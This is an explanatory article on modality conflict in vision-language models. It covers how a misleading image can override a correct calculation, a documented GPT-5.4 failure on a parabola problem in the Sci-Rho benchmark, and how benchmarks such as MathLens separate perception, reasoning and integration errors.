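# Modality conflict in vision-language models: when a misleading image overrides a correct calculation

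## What a conflict between an image and a calculation is

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to answer questions about charts, geometry diagrams, scanned forms and photographs. A modality is the form in which information arrives, here image or text. A modality conflict occurs when the image and another source support different answers. The other source may be text from the user or the model's own calculation.

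In one kind of failure, visual override, the model has a correct symbolic result, or the means to reach it, but answers according to a misleading visual impression. Azmi, Hanif and colleagues published an example in *Sci-Rho* (2026) in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved one version of a parabola problem but failed a very similar one. The opposite failure also occurs in experiments, where a model repeats a sentence that the image plainly contradicts.

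### How a model gets from a picture to an answer

Most current large VLMs have three parts, according to *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making them more efficient: a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The projector maps those vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) spells out what happens next. The projected image vectors go in front of the text tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the two together make a single sequence:

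X = [v₁, …, vₙ, t₁, …, tₘ]

The language model passes this sequence through many layers of attention, an operation by which each position collects information from other positions. A causal mask restricts each position to what came before it. The model then writes its response one token at a time, so that the probability of a whole response Y is a product:

p(Y | v, t) = ∏ⱼ p(yⱼ | v, t, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

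The model predicts each new token from the image, the supplied text and everything it has written so far, and it outputs only text. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains that training excludes image tokens from the prediction task, so a model of this kind cannot draw a second graph to check the first unless someone connects it to a drawing tool.

Many models write a chain of thought, the reasoning steps that come before the final answer. In the formula, these steps are earlier values of y. When the model writes its answer, its earlier calculation is in the same sequence as the picture, and the formula gives neither priority.

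The standard design also has no separate part that compares a visual reading with a calculation. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) points out that this way of adding vision can leave the language model largely unchanged and confines all special treatment of images to the encoder and the projector. Those two parts finish their work before any calculation exists. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) note in *Encoded but Unused* that image tokens usually come before the question, so the causal mask prevents them from receiving any information from it. The same must be true of the calculation, which comes even later. The model can attend to the image tokens again while it reasons, but it cannot re-encode the image using what it has worked out.

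Arbitration is whatever process in the model settles a disagreement between the sources. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, describe it as implicit, with no mechanism for explicitly weighing competing cues. This describes the model's design. Training could in principle teach a language model to compare the cues anyway, and whether it has done so is an empirical question.

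The chain of thought is an imperfect record of how a model reached its answer. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) reviews a growing body of work that questions whether written reasoning reflects the computation behind an answer. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) documents correct answers that follow steps with no basis in the image, as well as wrong answers that follow steps faithful to it.

### Which sources disagree

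Suppose a model has to find the slope of a straight line on a graph. The line passes through two points, with their coordinates, (0, 1) and (4, 3), printed beside them. The slope is (3 − 1)/(4 − 0) = 1/2. But a unit on the vertical axis is drawn twice as long as a unit on the horizontal axis, so the line rises at 45 degrees on the page, which usually indicates a slope of 1.

A model that calculates a slope of 1/2 here faces a conflict between how the image looks and its own calculation. If the prompt also stated that the line passes through (0, 1) and (4, 5), the image would conflict with supplied text. If the axes were instead labeled "Celsius" and "Fahrenheit", the image would conflict with remembered knowledge, since the true conversion line has a slope of 9/5.

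The literature often uses the same name for these. *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines a modality conflict as Info(V) ≠ Info(T), meaning that the visual and textual inputs carry inconsistent information about objects, their attributes or their relationships. By that definition the original slope problem contains no conflict, because its text contains only a question. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider scheme, which covers conflicts between any two of three sources: the image, the text and the knowledge stored in the model's parameters. A calculation is not one of these sources either, because the model produces it while answering.

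Tang and colleagues draw a useful distinction between objective and effective conflicts. An objective conflict exists in the input and the model's stored knowledge before any reasoning starts. An effective conflict is active at a particular reasoning step, when the model relies on incompatible facts. They gave three models problems with a built-in contradiction and found effective conflicts in 78% to 90% of the responses, depending on the model. In the other responses, the contradiction did not appear in the written reasoning.

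Conflicts between an image and supplied text are the easiest to build, and so the most studied. In *Mixed Signals*, Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025) paired the plot of a polynomial with an expression in which they had changed one root. Finding the roots from that expression takes algebra, but the expression is wrong, so the test is a poor stand-in for visual override. *ChitraMiti* (2026), a benchmark of geometry problems in Bengali, includes a test in which one spatial relation in a written description contradicts the diagram. Accuracy fell in all five models, from between 16.2% and 34.0% to between 11.5% and 22.5%. The models already failed most of the problems with unaltered text, so the drop is weak evidence about stronger models.

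In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) tested conflicts with a model's own reasoning more directly. They inserted one false sentence about the picture at the start of the model's thinking, as though the model had written it, and let the model continue from there. They tested ten open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download) and counted only problems that the model could solve without interference. The models returned to the right answer only 50% of the time with photographs, compared with 86% when a written description replaced the photograph.

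The researchers then moved the same false sentence into the user's prompt. Recovery on photographs rose from 17% to 64% for Kimi-VL-A3B and fell from 84% to 37% for Gemma-4-26B. This is a good reason to treat the two conflicts separately, because a model that readily overrules the user may rarely overrule itself, and vice versa. The experiment is limited as evidence on visual override, though, because the planted sentence was an observation ("the walls are blue") rather than a calculation, and the image was right while the text was wrong.

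Remembered knowledge is harder to control, because nobody can remove it from the model for a comparison. *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (2026) addresses this by comparing software diagrams that agree with prior knowledge with ones that contradict it. Eight open models averaged about 68% accuracy on the first kind and 35% on the second. Quadrupling the area of the images left the gap at about 33 points, so poor legibility does not explain it. The larger models in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family had a gap of about two points or less. Memory can also affect the results of other experiments. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) notes that studies which supply conflicting context as images often do not control for what the model already believes. If the supplied text matches common knowledge and the image does not, a model that appears to follow the text may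 be relying on memory.

An image can also contain conflicting information. If the label beside the second point still reads (4, 3) but the dot is level with the 5 on the vertical axis, "following the image" could mean using either the label or the dot's position. Teker and colleagues studied a very simple version of this conflict, based on psychology's Stroop task, in which colour words are printed in ink of another colour. CLIP, an older model that scores how well a caption fits an image, picked the right word for 97.8% of these images but the right ink colour for only about 20%. When the researchers scrambled the letters into a nonword, about 78% of its choices matched the ink, so the colour was available to the model but a legible word displaced it. A printed coordinate might displace a drawn shape in the same way, which would be the reverse of visual override, although graphs are very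 different from colour words.

### Where the answer goes wrong

Back to the original line, with its slope of 1/2 and its 45-degree climb. A model that answers 1 may have got there by any of these routes:

- **Reading.** It takes the second point to be (4, 5) and correctly computes (5 − 1)/4 = 1.
- **Reasoning.** It reads both points correctly but slips on a sign, and computes (3 + 1)/4 = 1.
- **Arbitration.** It reads both points correctly, computes 1/2, and then answers 1 because the line looks like a line of slope 1.

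Only the arbitration failure involves a correct result that the visual impression overrides. The failures all produce the same final answer, but each needs a different fix.

In *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*, Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 926 geometry problems to separate such causes. For each problem, they wrote short questions about single facts in the diagram (about seven on average) to test reading, and a full written description to test reasoning without the diagram. If a model passes both tests but fails the original problem, they count the failure as multimodal-specific, or an integration error.

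An integration error may not be an arbitration failure, because the category holds whatever the other two tests leave unexplained. Chung and colleagues allow that this may include low-level trouble with vision, such as locating the relevant lines in the diagram. A model might also read each fact correctly when asked about it alone but fail to look for one of them in the full problem, in which case no sources compete. Visual override should show up among the integration errors, but counting them gives at best an upper limit on how often it happens in models that can do both parts.

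Other researchers classify errors by what happens inside the network. Veikherman and colleagues separate errors in which the model never encoded the necessary visual evidence from errors in which it encoded the evidence but failed to use it. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction, between perceptual and cognitive failure. Both schemes group bad reasoning with bad arbitration, since the evidence was present in each case. Both also depend on probes, small classifiers trained to extract a fact from the model's internal activity. A probe can miss a fact that the model encodes in a complicated form, or guess the fact from a related clue.

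It is hard to tell when a model decides between conflicting information, even from the full text of its response. Lyu and colleagues compared the answer each model settled on in its thinking with its final answer. Of the 2,914 responses whose thinking settled on the false answer, 742 ended with the correct one. Only 22 of the 24,451 responses they examined went from correct thinking to the false answer. Visual override also goes from a correct result to a wrong answer, but in this study the false information was a planted sentence and the image supported the correct answer, so the low count cannot be assumed to hold for misleading graphs.

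### What a good response would be

Sometimes the task determines which source a model should rely on. In contest geometry, it should use the printed measurements rather than the look of the figure, which is why figures carry the familiar warning "not drawn to scale". In one sample problem, Chung and colleagues deliberately drew an obtuse angle as an acute one so that nobody could estimate the answer by eye. In other tasks, the model should rely on the picture. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a surfing dog, paired with a question about the colour of the ball. The photograph contains no ball, and they want the response to say so.

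If nothing shows whether the image or the calculation is right, choosing one is a mistake even if the choice happens to be correct. Pezeshkpour and colleagues say a model should ideally detect the discrepancy and report it. *RoSci* (2026), which tests science questions with wrong or missing information, also allows a model to ask for clarification or reject the question. Its best-performing VLM scored 31.95 for robustness on its own, while a method that first checks each question's premises scored 44.77. Models also reported few mismatches in *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026), which adds misleading text to scenes. Gemini-2.5-Flash identified 35.2% of the altered images as conflicts and GPT-4o-mini identified 13.9%, though both models are now old.

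A model can often resolve a conflict between a picture and its own calculation by looking at the picture again. If the model misread the coordinates, its calculation is wrong even when the algebra is correct, and a glance at the graph is a sensible way to catch the error. In the slope example, the model calculates a slope of 1/2 but sees a line at 45 degrees, so it should recheck the axes, whose unequal units explain the mismatch. In visual override, the model wrongly replaces its result with its visual impression without making this check.

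Some experiments are designed so that neither of the conflicting answers is wrong. Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *Which Source Wins?*, showed models a picture of one arithmetic problem together with the text of another. In their example, an answer of 18 is image-following, because the pictured problem supports it, and an answer of 3 is text-following. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, use the same kind of design to separate how a model arbitrates between conflicting evidence from how accurately it answers. A high rate of image-following in such a study is therefore not evidence of visual override. Ghosh and colleagues also exclude responses that match neither answer from their preference estimates, so a model that only reported the mismatch would get no credit for doing so.

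### What each kind of study can establish

A transcript records what a model wrote in one case and in what order, but it doesn't prove that the written steps produced the answer. A benchmark measures how often something happens, but not why. *Sci-Rho*, for example, generates ten variants of every problem to measure how often incidental changes break a solution. In controlled conflicts, researchers decide what each source supports, so they can tell which one the answer follows. They can't tell from these tests how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use, which is why Tang and colleagues present theirs as a stress test. Internal measurements can provide correlational or causal evidence. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) could read from a network's activity what the image showed, what the caption stated and whether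 the two agreed, which proves only that the information was present. When they then amplified the output of single attention heads, small components of the network, the answers shifted between image and caption, which is evidence that those heads influence the answer.

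## One documented failure and the benchmark that revealed it

GPT-5.4 solved one version of the parabola problem and failed another. The problem is Mat020 in Sci-Rho, the benchmark by Azmi and colleagues. Its figure shows a parabola and a secant, a straight line that cuts the curve at two points, A and B. The question asks for the x-coordinate of T, the point on the curve where the tangent (the line that touches the curve and has the curve's slope there) is parallel to the secant.

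### The right answer and the wrong one

Write the parabola as g(x) = ax² + bx + c, where a is not zero, and let p and q be the x-coordinates of A and B. The slope of the secant is the change in height divided by the change in x:

[g(q) − g(p)] / (q − p) = [a(q² − p²) + b(q − p)] / (q − p) = a(p + q) + b

The slope of the tangent at T is the derivative of g at that point, 2ax + b. Parallel lines have equal slopes, so:

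2ax + b = a(p + q) + b, and therefore x = (p + q)/2

The coefficients cancel, so T is always horizontally halfway between A and B, however steep the parabola is and wherever it sits on the page. This doesn't hold for curves in general. Aczel (1985) proved essentially the converse, that the midpoint property characterizes quadratic polynomials.

In variant 04 of the problem, the curve is x² + 2, A is at (−2.48, 8.15) and B is at (1.68, 4.82). The midpoint is (−2.48 + 1.68)/2 = −0.40. GPT-5.4 got this right by dividing −0.80 by 2. (For this particular curve, −0.80 is both the sum of the two x-coordinates and the slope of the secant.)

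The correct answer in variant 07 is 0.01. The model read the curve as 2x² − 4x + 3 and wrote early in its response that the points were "symmetric around x = 0.01", which already gives the answer. It then proposed using the Mean Value Theorem, which guarantees that a smooth curve has a point like T somewhere between A and B, to solve the problem exactly. It later described the points as only "approximately symmetric" and gave a wrong final answer.

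Azmi and colleagues attribute this to distraction. They say the model started correctly, but the figure shows T close to x = 0, and this visual cue overrode the exact computation. If they are right, variant 07 is a case of visual override in the full sense, because the model's own working contains the correct result.

### Other explanations for the error

The figure in variant 07 is accurate, though. T is almost on the vertical axis, and the picture matches the calculation as closely as a picture can. On a plot 8 units wide and 800 pixels across, a distance of 0.01 is a single pixel, so nobody could tell 0 from 0.01 by eye. In the earlier example, by contrast, a line with slope 1/2 climbs at 45 degrees, so the graph suggests an answer that is wrong by a factor of two. If the model did rely on the picture in variant 07, its mistake was to take the second decimal place from the less precise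 source.

Whether this mistake counts as an error also depends on the size of the correct answer, because Sci-Rho accepts numerical answers within 1% of it. When the correct answer is 0.01, the accepted range is 0.0099 to 0.0101, so an answer of 0 fails. If the whole drawing were moved three units to the right, the correct answer would be 3.01 and T would appear to sit at 3. The tolerance would then be about 0.03, so an answer of 3 would pass. The failure is therefore less dramatic than it looks, and the benchmark may also be scoring similar mistakes as correct.

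A model could also have made this mistake by rounding, without using T's position in the figure. If the curve is 2x² − 4x + 3, its slope at x = 0.01 is 4(0.01) − 4 = −3.96, and the secant must have the same slope. Rounding −3.96 to −4 gives 4x − 4 = −4, so x = 0. Rounding would also explain the success on variant 04, where the model concluded that the x-coordinate was "approximately −0.4" and the correct answer is −0.40. A model that always rounded to one decimal place and ignored the figure would pass that variant but fail variant 07, where it would answer 0.0. The phrase "approximately symmetric" fits this explanation about as well as it fits the model having looked at the graph.

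Azmi and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with its reasoning effort set to "none", so, unlike in many other transcripts, the numbered steps in the response are all the working there was, with no hidden chain of thought behind them. But those steps don't clearly state the proposed cause, so the transcript can't confirm it. The researchers infer the distraction from where T sits in the figure and where the response went wrong.

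Azmi and colleagues also ran the model at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at 1.0 a second attempt at the same problem can easily produce a different answer. If GPT-5.4 had a 90% chance of solving each variant regardless of the picture, it would still get exactly one of the two right 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). They also selected this pair from nearly 2,000 English mathematics responses from GPT-5.4, about 190 of them wrong, and they present variant 07 as a notable case rather than a typical one.

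How often does this happen, then? Their own error analysis doesn't say. They inspected 52 templates (a template is a problem with its variants) on which GPT-5.4 had given incorrect answers, and sorted the failures into three types:

- **Figure-reading errors (63.5%):** the model takes a wrong value from the image or miscounts objects in it.
- **Knowledge errors (28.8%):** the logic is flawed, for example because the model applies a theorem where it doesn't hold, makes an unstated assumption or invents information.
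- **Calculation errors (7.7%):** the logic is right but the arithmetic is wrong.

Visual override has no category of its own. Variant 07 doesn't fit any of the existing categories well, because the model appears to have read the figure well enough, named a valid method and stated the right midpoint. One person might classify it as a knowledge error because the model assumed T was at zero, while another might call it a calculation error. Based on the published scores, GPT-5.4 failed at least one English variant of about 134 templates, so the 52 templates are well short of the full set. The frequency of visual override in Sci-Rho is unknown, but the large share of figure-reading errors suggests that the model starts a calculation with wrong input much more often than it abandons a correct one.

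### How the benchmark measures consistency

Sci-Rho contains 606 templates, each a small Python program that draws the image, fills in the numbers and works out the solution. The templates cover mathematics (199), physics (195), chemistry (137), computer science (52) and biology (23) at secondary-school or pre-university level. The researchers generated ten variants from each template by changing details such as numerical values, colours, shapes, the arrangement of objects or the type of function. They put the questions into seven languages (English, Indonesian, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Kazakh and Swahili) but kept the text inside the images in English. They tested 17 models on the resulting 42,420 questions.

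Azmi and colleagues cite earlier work by Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), who changed the numbers in written mathematics problems and found that the performance of language models varied noticeably. Zou and colleagues did something similar for images in DynaMath (2025), a benchmark of visual mathematics problems, and concluded that VLMs are sensitive to changes in the input even when the solution requires the same knowledge and steps.

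Azmi and colleagues believe that Sci-Rho is the first benchmark to vary images in this way for the other sciences, or in any language besides English. This is doubtful for physics, because *PRiSM* (Imani, Moon and colleagues, 2025) had already introduced a "fully dynamic" multimodal benchmark with more than 24,750 university-level problems in physics and mathematics.

Sci-Rho takes its two main measures from DynaMath. Let N be the number of templates and M the number of variants of each, here ten. The indicator I is 1 if the model's answer to variant j of template i matches the correct answer, and 0 if it doesn't. Average-case accuracy is the share of all variants that the model answers correctly:

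A_avg = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/M) Σⱼ I[Ans(i, j) = GT(i, j)]

Worst-case accuracy is the share of templates for which it answers every variant correctly:

A_wst = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ I[Ans(i, j) = GT(i, j)]

The minimum over j is 1 only if all ten answers are right, so a template with even one wrong answer scores 0. A model that solves all ten variants of one problem and nine of the ten variants of another has an average-case accuracy of 95% and a worst-case accuracy of 50%.

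In English mathematics, GPT-5.4 has an average-case accuracy of 90.3% and a worst-case accuracy of 72.4%. Some drop is expected from any model that makes mistakes. If GPT-5.4 had a 90.3% chance of getting each variant right, independently of the others, it would solve all ten with a probability of 0.903¹⁰, or about 36%, which is half its actual score. The table makes the same comparison for several models in English mathematics, with the average-case accuracy raised to the tenth power in the last column.

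| Model | Temperature | Average-case | Worst-case | Worst-case if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0 | 90.3% | 72.4% | 36% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0 | 86.2% | 66.3% | 23% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.0 | 85.1% | 60.3% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 1.0 | 82.1% | 49.2% | 14% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0 | 71.4% | 33.7% | 3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0 | 61.5% | 25.6% | 1% |

The failures cluster in certain problems. GPT-5.4 gave about 193 wrong answers in English mathematics. If these were scattered at random, they would have affected about 127 of the 199 templates, but they affected only 55. The clustering is only partial, however. If the model solved either all or none of each template's variants, its worst-case accuracy would equal its average-case accuracy of 90.3%. On the 55 templates that it failed at least once, GPT-5.4 still answered an average of six or seven variants out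 of ten correctly. It can solve most of these problems, including Mat020, but not reliably.

Azmi and colleagues also scored the written steps of five of the models. Recall is the share of steps in the reference solution that the model covers, precision is the share of the model's steps that are valid, and F1 combines the two. In mathematics, GPT-5.4 has an average F1 of 88.0, but only 67.8 when each template is scored by its worst variant. GPT-5.4 was also the judge, which could bias the scores, but Gemini-2.5-Pro gave similar scores of 86.5 and 66.5 when it judged the same responses. These step scores could help to find more cases like variant 07, because visual override should produce nearly perfect steps and a wrong final answer. Rounding would produce the same pattern, so somebody would still have to read the responses.

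The researchers also measured attention in a much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. They compared the attention per image token with the attention per token across both image and text. This ratio was lowest for questions in Chinese and highest for questions in Kazakh and Hindi. The result does not explain why GPT-5.4 failed on the parabola.

### Chance, the numbers or the picture

The gap between average-case and worst-case accuracy can be large even when changing the image has no effect on a model, so the gap alone doesn't measure how much such changes disturb it. Suppose a model solves a hard template 65% of the time by luck, whatever the numbers and the drawing. Its chance of solving all ten variants is 0.65¹⁰, about 1.3%. The template would almost certainly count as a worst-case failure, and the model would wrongly appear sensitive to the changes between variants.

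This kind of luck is common in mathematics. Ruhr University Bochum (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put difficult unpublished questions to five language models once each, leaving 41 unsolved. When they gave the same questions to the best three models another 20 times, only 16 remained unsolved. Christian Stump, one of the researchers, notes that a model's answers to "the exact same question" vary significantly.

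Randomness in the models' output can't explain all of the variation in Sci-Rho. Azmi and colleagues ran Gemini-2.5-Pro at a temperature of 0, which removes most of that randomness, so repeated runs on the same variant should usually give the same answer. Its mathematics score still fell 19.9 points from the average to the worst case, slightly more than GPT-5.4's. At least for this model, something in the variants themselves causes the drop.

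But variants 04 and 07 of the parabola problem differ in the equation, the coordinates of A and B, the shape of the drawn curve, and how close the answer is to zero. Repeated runs of variant 07 would show whether the failure is stable. If GPT-5.4 solved it 19 times out of 20, the published transcript would be a rare error and hardly worth explaining. If it failed 19 times out of 20, the variant would clearly be difficult for it, but the difficulty could still lie in the numbers.

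To find out whether the picture is responsible, a researcher would need to change only the picture. One way is to erase the dot that marks T and keep the curve and the printed coordinates. The problem would still be solvable because the midpoint formula doesn't use the dot. If the failure rate fell, the dot's position would be the cause, but if it stayed the same, rounding would become the better explanation. Another test is to give the equation and coordinates in words, without a figure, and see whether the model still changes 0.01 to something else. Each version needs many runs because a single run can't establish a failure rate.

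Newer models are much more accurate on simple questions but still not perfectly consistent. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that each family has an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across a whole family, they averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

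The calculation from Sci-Rho gives a different result here. A model that is right 96% to 98% of the time, with independent errors, would get four in a row right about 85% to 92% of the time, which is close to what Kelly and colleagues measured. The top five models also solved every family at least once. Their remaining errors look more like occasional slips than repeated failures on the same problems. But the questions are far easier than those in Sci-Rho, so newer models may still fail in clusters on harder material.

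In the exam, 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception, where extra reasoning time helped much less than it did with text and symbols. This matters for interpreting GPT-5.4's results, because its reasoning was switched off. A longer chain of thought might well have caught the error in variant 07, where the model had already written the right number, but it would probably do less for the figure-reading errors that made up most of the failures in Sci-Rho. Kelly and colleagues were measuring reliability, though, and their headline scores don't distinguish a model that misperceives a picture from one that drops a correct calculation because of it.

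### When algebra hides weak seeing

Other researchers have read VLMs' solutions and found models that rely on calculation when they can't read a picture well, which is close to the reverse of the parabola case.

Guo, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *RBench-V*, collected 803 questions that people would normally solve by drawing, such as geometry problems that need an extra line or mazes that need a traced path. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o3, scored 25.8%, while human experts scored 82.3%. o3 did far better in mathematics (48.3%) than in physics (20.4%), counting (22.1%) or games (17.1%). Guo and colleagues don't take this as a sign of better visual reasoning, because they found that models often turned geometry problems into algebra and solved them in text, while human experts tended to prefer geometric solutions.

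OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, seems to have been better than GPT-4o at calculation but not at working with images. It scored 34.7% in mathematics, against 24.4% for GPT-4o, but outside mathematics the two were almost level, at 11.0% and 11.2%. If o1 had been better at working with images, it should also have done better on the mazes and counting problems. The mathematics questions may just have been closer to what o1 had practised, but that would also be an advantage in calculation. All of these models are old now, and their scores are no guide to what current ones can do.

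Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026) describe the same behaviour with graphs in *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding*. Their benchmark has more than 13,000 questions about images made of separate symbols, such as circuit diagrams and chemical formulas, where one misread mark can change the meaning of the whole. The questions progress from recognizing a symbol to reasoning with several, then to checking or correcting them. In mathematics, models frequently failed at the lowest level, which involved identifying a type of function or the shape of a graph, but sometimes did better at the higher levels. They could misread a curve and still produce a plausible explanation based on general facts about logarithmic, exponential or quadratic functions.

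The higher-level questions contain more text and look more like familiar exercises, so a model has more to work with besides the image. Li and colleagues make the same point, and they find that this compensation fails when the answer depends on a local detail of the drawing. In physics, a model could recite Ohm's law correctly and then confuse the form of the quantity on the graph. When asked to find malformed handwritten Chinese characters, models silently replaced them with the nearest real characters, which they expected to see.

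Much of this evidence has the same weakness as the parabola transcript, because Li and colleagues infer how the models reached their answers partly from the models' written explanations. They warn against taking a long, rigorous-looking derivation at face value. Scores at different levels also help, but the levels contain different tasks, so a higher score on one can't prove that a model answered any particular question without using the picture.

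The parabola problem allows this kind of bypass because a model can solve it by averaging two printed x-coordinates, without looking at the curve. GPT-5.4's success on variant 04 is therefore weak evidence that it saw the parabola properly. If a model misread the equation in variant 07 as 2x² + 4x + 3, with a plus sign instead of a minus, the midpoint method would still give 0.01 and hide the mistake. If it used the derivative instead, with the correct secant slope of −3.96, it would solve 4x + 4 = −3.96 and get x = −1.99. Every step after the misreading would be valid. The quickest way to catch the error would be to look at the figure, where T is clearly next to zero.

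## Tests that present the same problem as text and as an image

Putting the parabola problem into words would help show whether its figure caused GPT-5.4's mistake. Several benchmarks make this kind of comparison on a large scale. They present each problem once as text and once as an image, and compare the answers. Both versions contain the same information, so these tests involve no modality conflict, and failing them doesn't necessarily mean that an image overrode anything.

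If the text and the image carry the same information, a change of answer must come from how the model handles the form or from chance. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't rule out chance, because even a trivial change to the input can change the model's reasoning. The ideal study would therefore compare how often the model's answers differ between text and image with how often they differ between two wordings of the same problem.

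IsoBench, an early benchmark of this kind published by Fu and colleagues in 2024, presents problems from mathematics, science, algorithms and games in several equivalent forms. Claude 3 Opus scored 28.7 points lower with images than with text. That model is long out of date, but IsoBench is still useful as a source of problems, which other researchers have altered so that the image and the text disagree.

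### Sorting the errors on geometry problems

The 926 geometry problems by Chung and colleagues form a benchmark called MathLens. They come from FormalGeo-7K, a collection that gives the facts of each problem as formal statements, such as Perpendicular(AB, BC). A program turns these statements into everything else. To draw the diagram, it first converts each statement into an equation about coordinates. Suppose that A lies p units to the right of B and q units above it, and that C lies r units to the right of B and s units above it. AB is then perpendicular to BC if:

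pr + qs = 0

The program searches for positions of the points that satisfy all such equations at once. For the text version, a template turns EqualLength(AB, CD) into "Segment AB is equal in length to segment CD". Other templates produce the reading questions, each with two options, such as which angle measures 50°, ABC or ABD. The program also removes from the main question any fact that the diagram supplies, so that a model can't answer without the diagram.

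One of the published problems shows a circle with centre D and points A, B and C on the circumference. Angle BDC is 170°, and the model must find angle CAB. An angle at the circumference is half the angle at the centre on the same arc, so the answer is 85°. One model subtracted 170 from 180, took the resulting 10° as the arc, halved it and answered 5°. Chung and colleagues call this a reasoning error, which fits the transcript, since the model started from the correct angle of 170°.

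The benchmark itself sorts errors without anybody reading a transcript. If a model answers 5° when it sees the diagram, the category depends on how it does on the other two tests:

- **Perception:** it picks the wrong angle when asked which one measures 170°, but gets 85° from the written description.
- **Reasoning:** it answers the reading questions correctly, but also gets the written version wrong.
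- **Perception and reasoning:** it fails both tests.
- **Integration:** it answers the reading questions correctly and gets 85° from the written description, but still answers 5° from the diagram.

Chung and colleagues used this scheme to compare models before and after reinforcement learning, which is further training that rewards good outputs. The training mainly reduced the errors in which a model failed both tests. Many of those problems then became integration errors, which made up a growing share of the remaining errors. This growth doesn't necessarily mean that the models developed a new weakness. A model could learn to read the facts about the circle and to solve the written version, but still answer 5° from the diagram. The problem would then count as an integration error, even though the final answer hadn't changed.

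Accuracy scores give a rough idea of how common perception and integration errors are. If a model solves 70% of the problems from text and 44% from diagrams, it solves at least 26% only from text, and its failures on the diagram versions of those problems are all errors of this kind. The last column of the table gives this minimum for several models. OVR-7B and Revisual-R1-7B both started as Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Their developers first fine-tuned them (trained them further on example answers) with text alone and then applied reinforcement learning with images.

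| Model | From text | From diagram | Solved only from text (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.9% | 33.2% | 5.7% |
| OVR-7B, text fine-tuning | 66.2% | 38.7% | 27.5% |
| OVR-7B, then reinforcement learning | 70.4% | 43.7% | 26.7% |
| Revisual-R1-7B, text fine-tuning | 62.3% | 39.2% | 23.1% |
| Revisual-R1-7B, then reinforcement learning | 63.8% | 45.8% | 18.0% |
| o3 | 74.5% | 61.4% | 13.1% |
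| Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | 84.1% | 64.4% | 19.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash (thinking) | 82.3% | 72.7% | 9.6% |

In OVR-7B and Revisual-R1-7B, fine-tuning on text opened the gap between performance on text and image versions of the same problem. The models learned a lot of geometry that they could use on written problems but mostly couldn't apply to diagrams. Reinforcement learning then narrowed the gap slightly in one model and by five points in the other. These public models also differ in training data and settings, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method.

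Misreading the image could easily account for the 13-point gap between OpenAI o3's scores on the text and image versions. The model answered between 92.8% and 100% of the reading questions correctly, depending on the kind of fact, but a typical problem has seven such facts. If o3 read each fact correctly 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would read all seven correctly only about 70% of the time (0.95⁷). Errors therefore have to be sorted problem by problem to determine how many come from misreading.

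Even then, some misreadings will get through. With two options, a model that can't see the answer has a 50% chance of guessing it, and it can also infer what the picture probably shows. In one published response, Revisual-R1-7B had to say whether V, W and Z or V, Y and Z lay on a straight line. It reasoned from a 25° label that the "most logical conclusion" was V, Y and Z, which was correct. Asked about the 25° angle in what appears to be the same figure, it argued that there was no line from V to Z, and again answered correctly. These two descriptions of the picture are incompatible, but the benchmark counts both as successful reading. If the model then fails the full problem but solves it from text, its misreading is recorded as an integration error. The sorting also doesn't show that a model calculated 85° and then abandoned it because of the picture.

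Chung and colleagues also altered the diagrams in ways that left the answers unchanged. Turning or mirroring the diagrams made almost no difference to o3, which scored 61.4% on the unaltered versions, 62.9% on the turned ones and 61.7% on the mirrored ones. Adding one to three random shapes cut its score to 49.9%, and adding random lines cut it to 51.9%.

The choice of diagram also affects the gap between text and image. After text fine-tuning, OVR-7B scored 46.7% on the diagrams from the original collection but only 38.7% on the redrawn ones. Chung and colleagues suspect that models benefit from familiar textbook styles. The redrawn diagrams are not always to scale, so some of them may also mislead the models, which would be closer to visual override. The scores alone aren't enough to tell how much each explanation contributes.

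### When the image is a picture of text

In MathLens, a model has to interpret a drawing. *Math Blind*, which also separates perception from reasoning, describes diagrams as a visual language that encodes relationships through symbols and their spatial arrangement. A screenshot of a paragraph is simpler to interpret, because once a model has recognized the words, it has the same information as in the text version.

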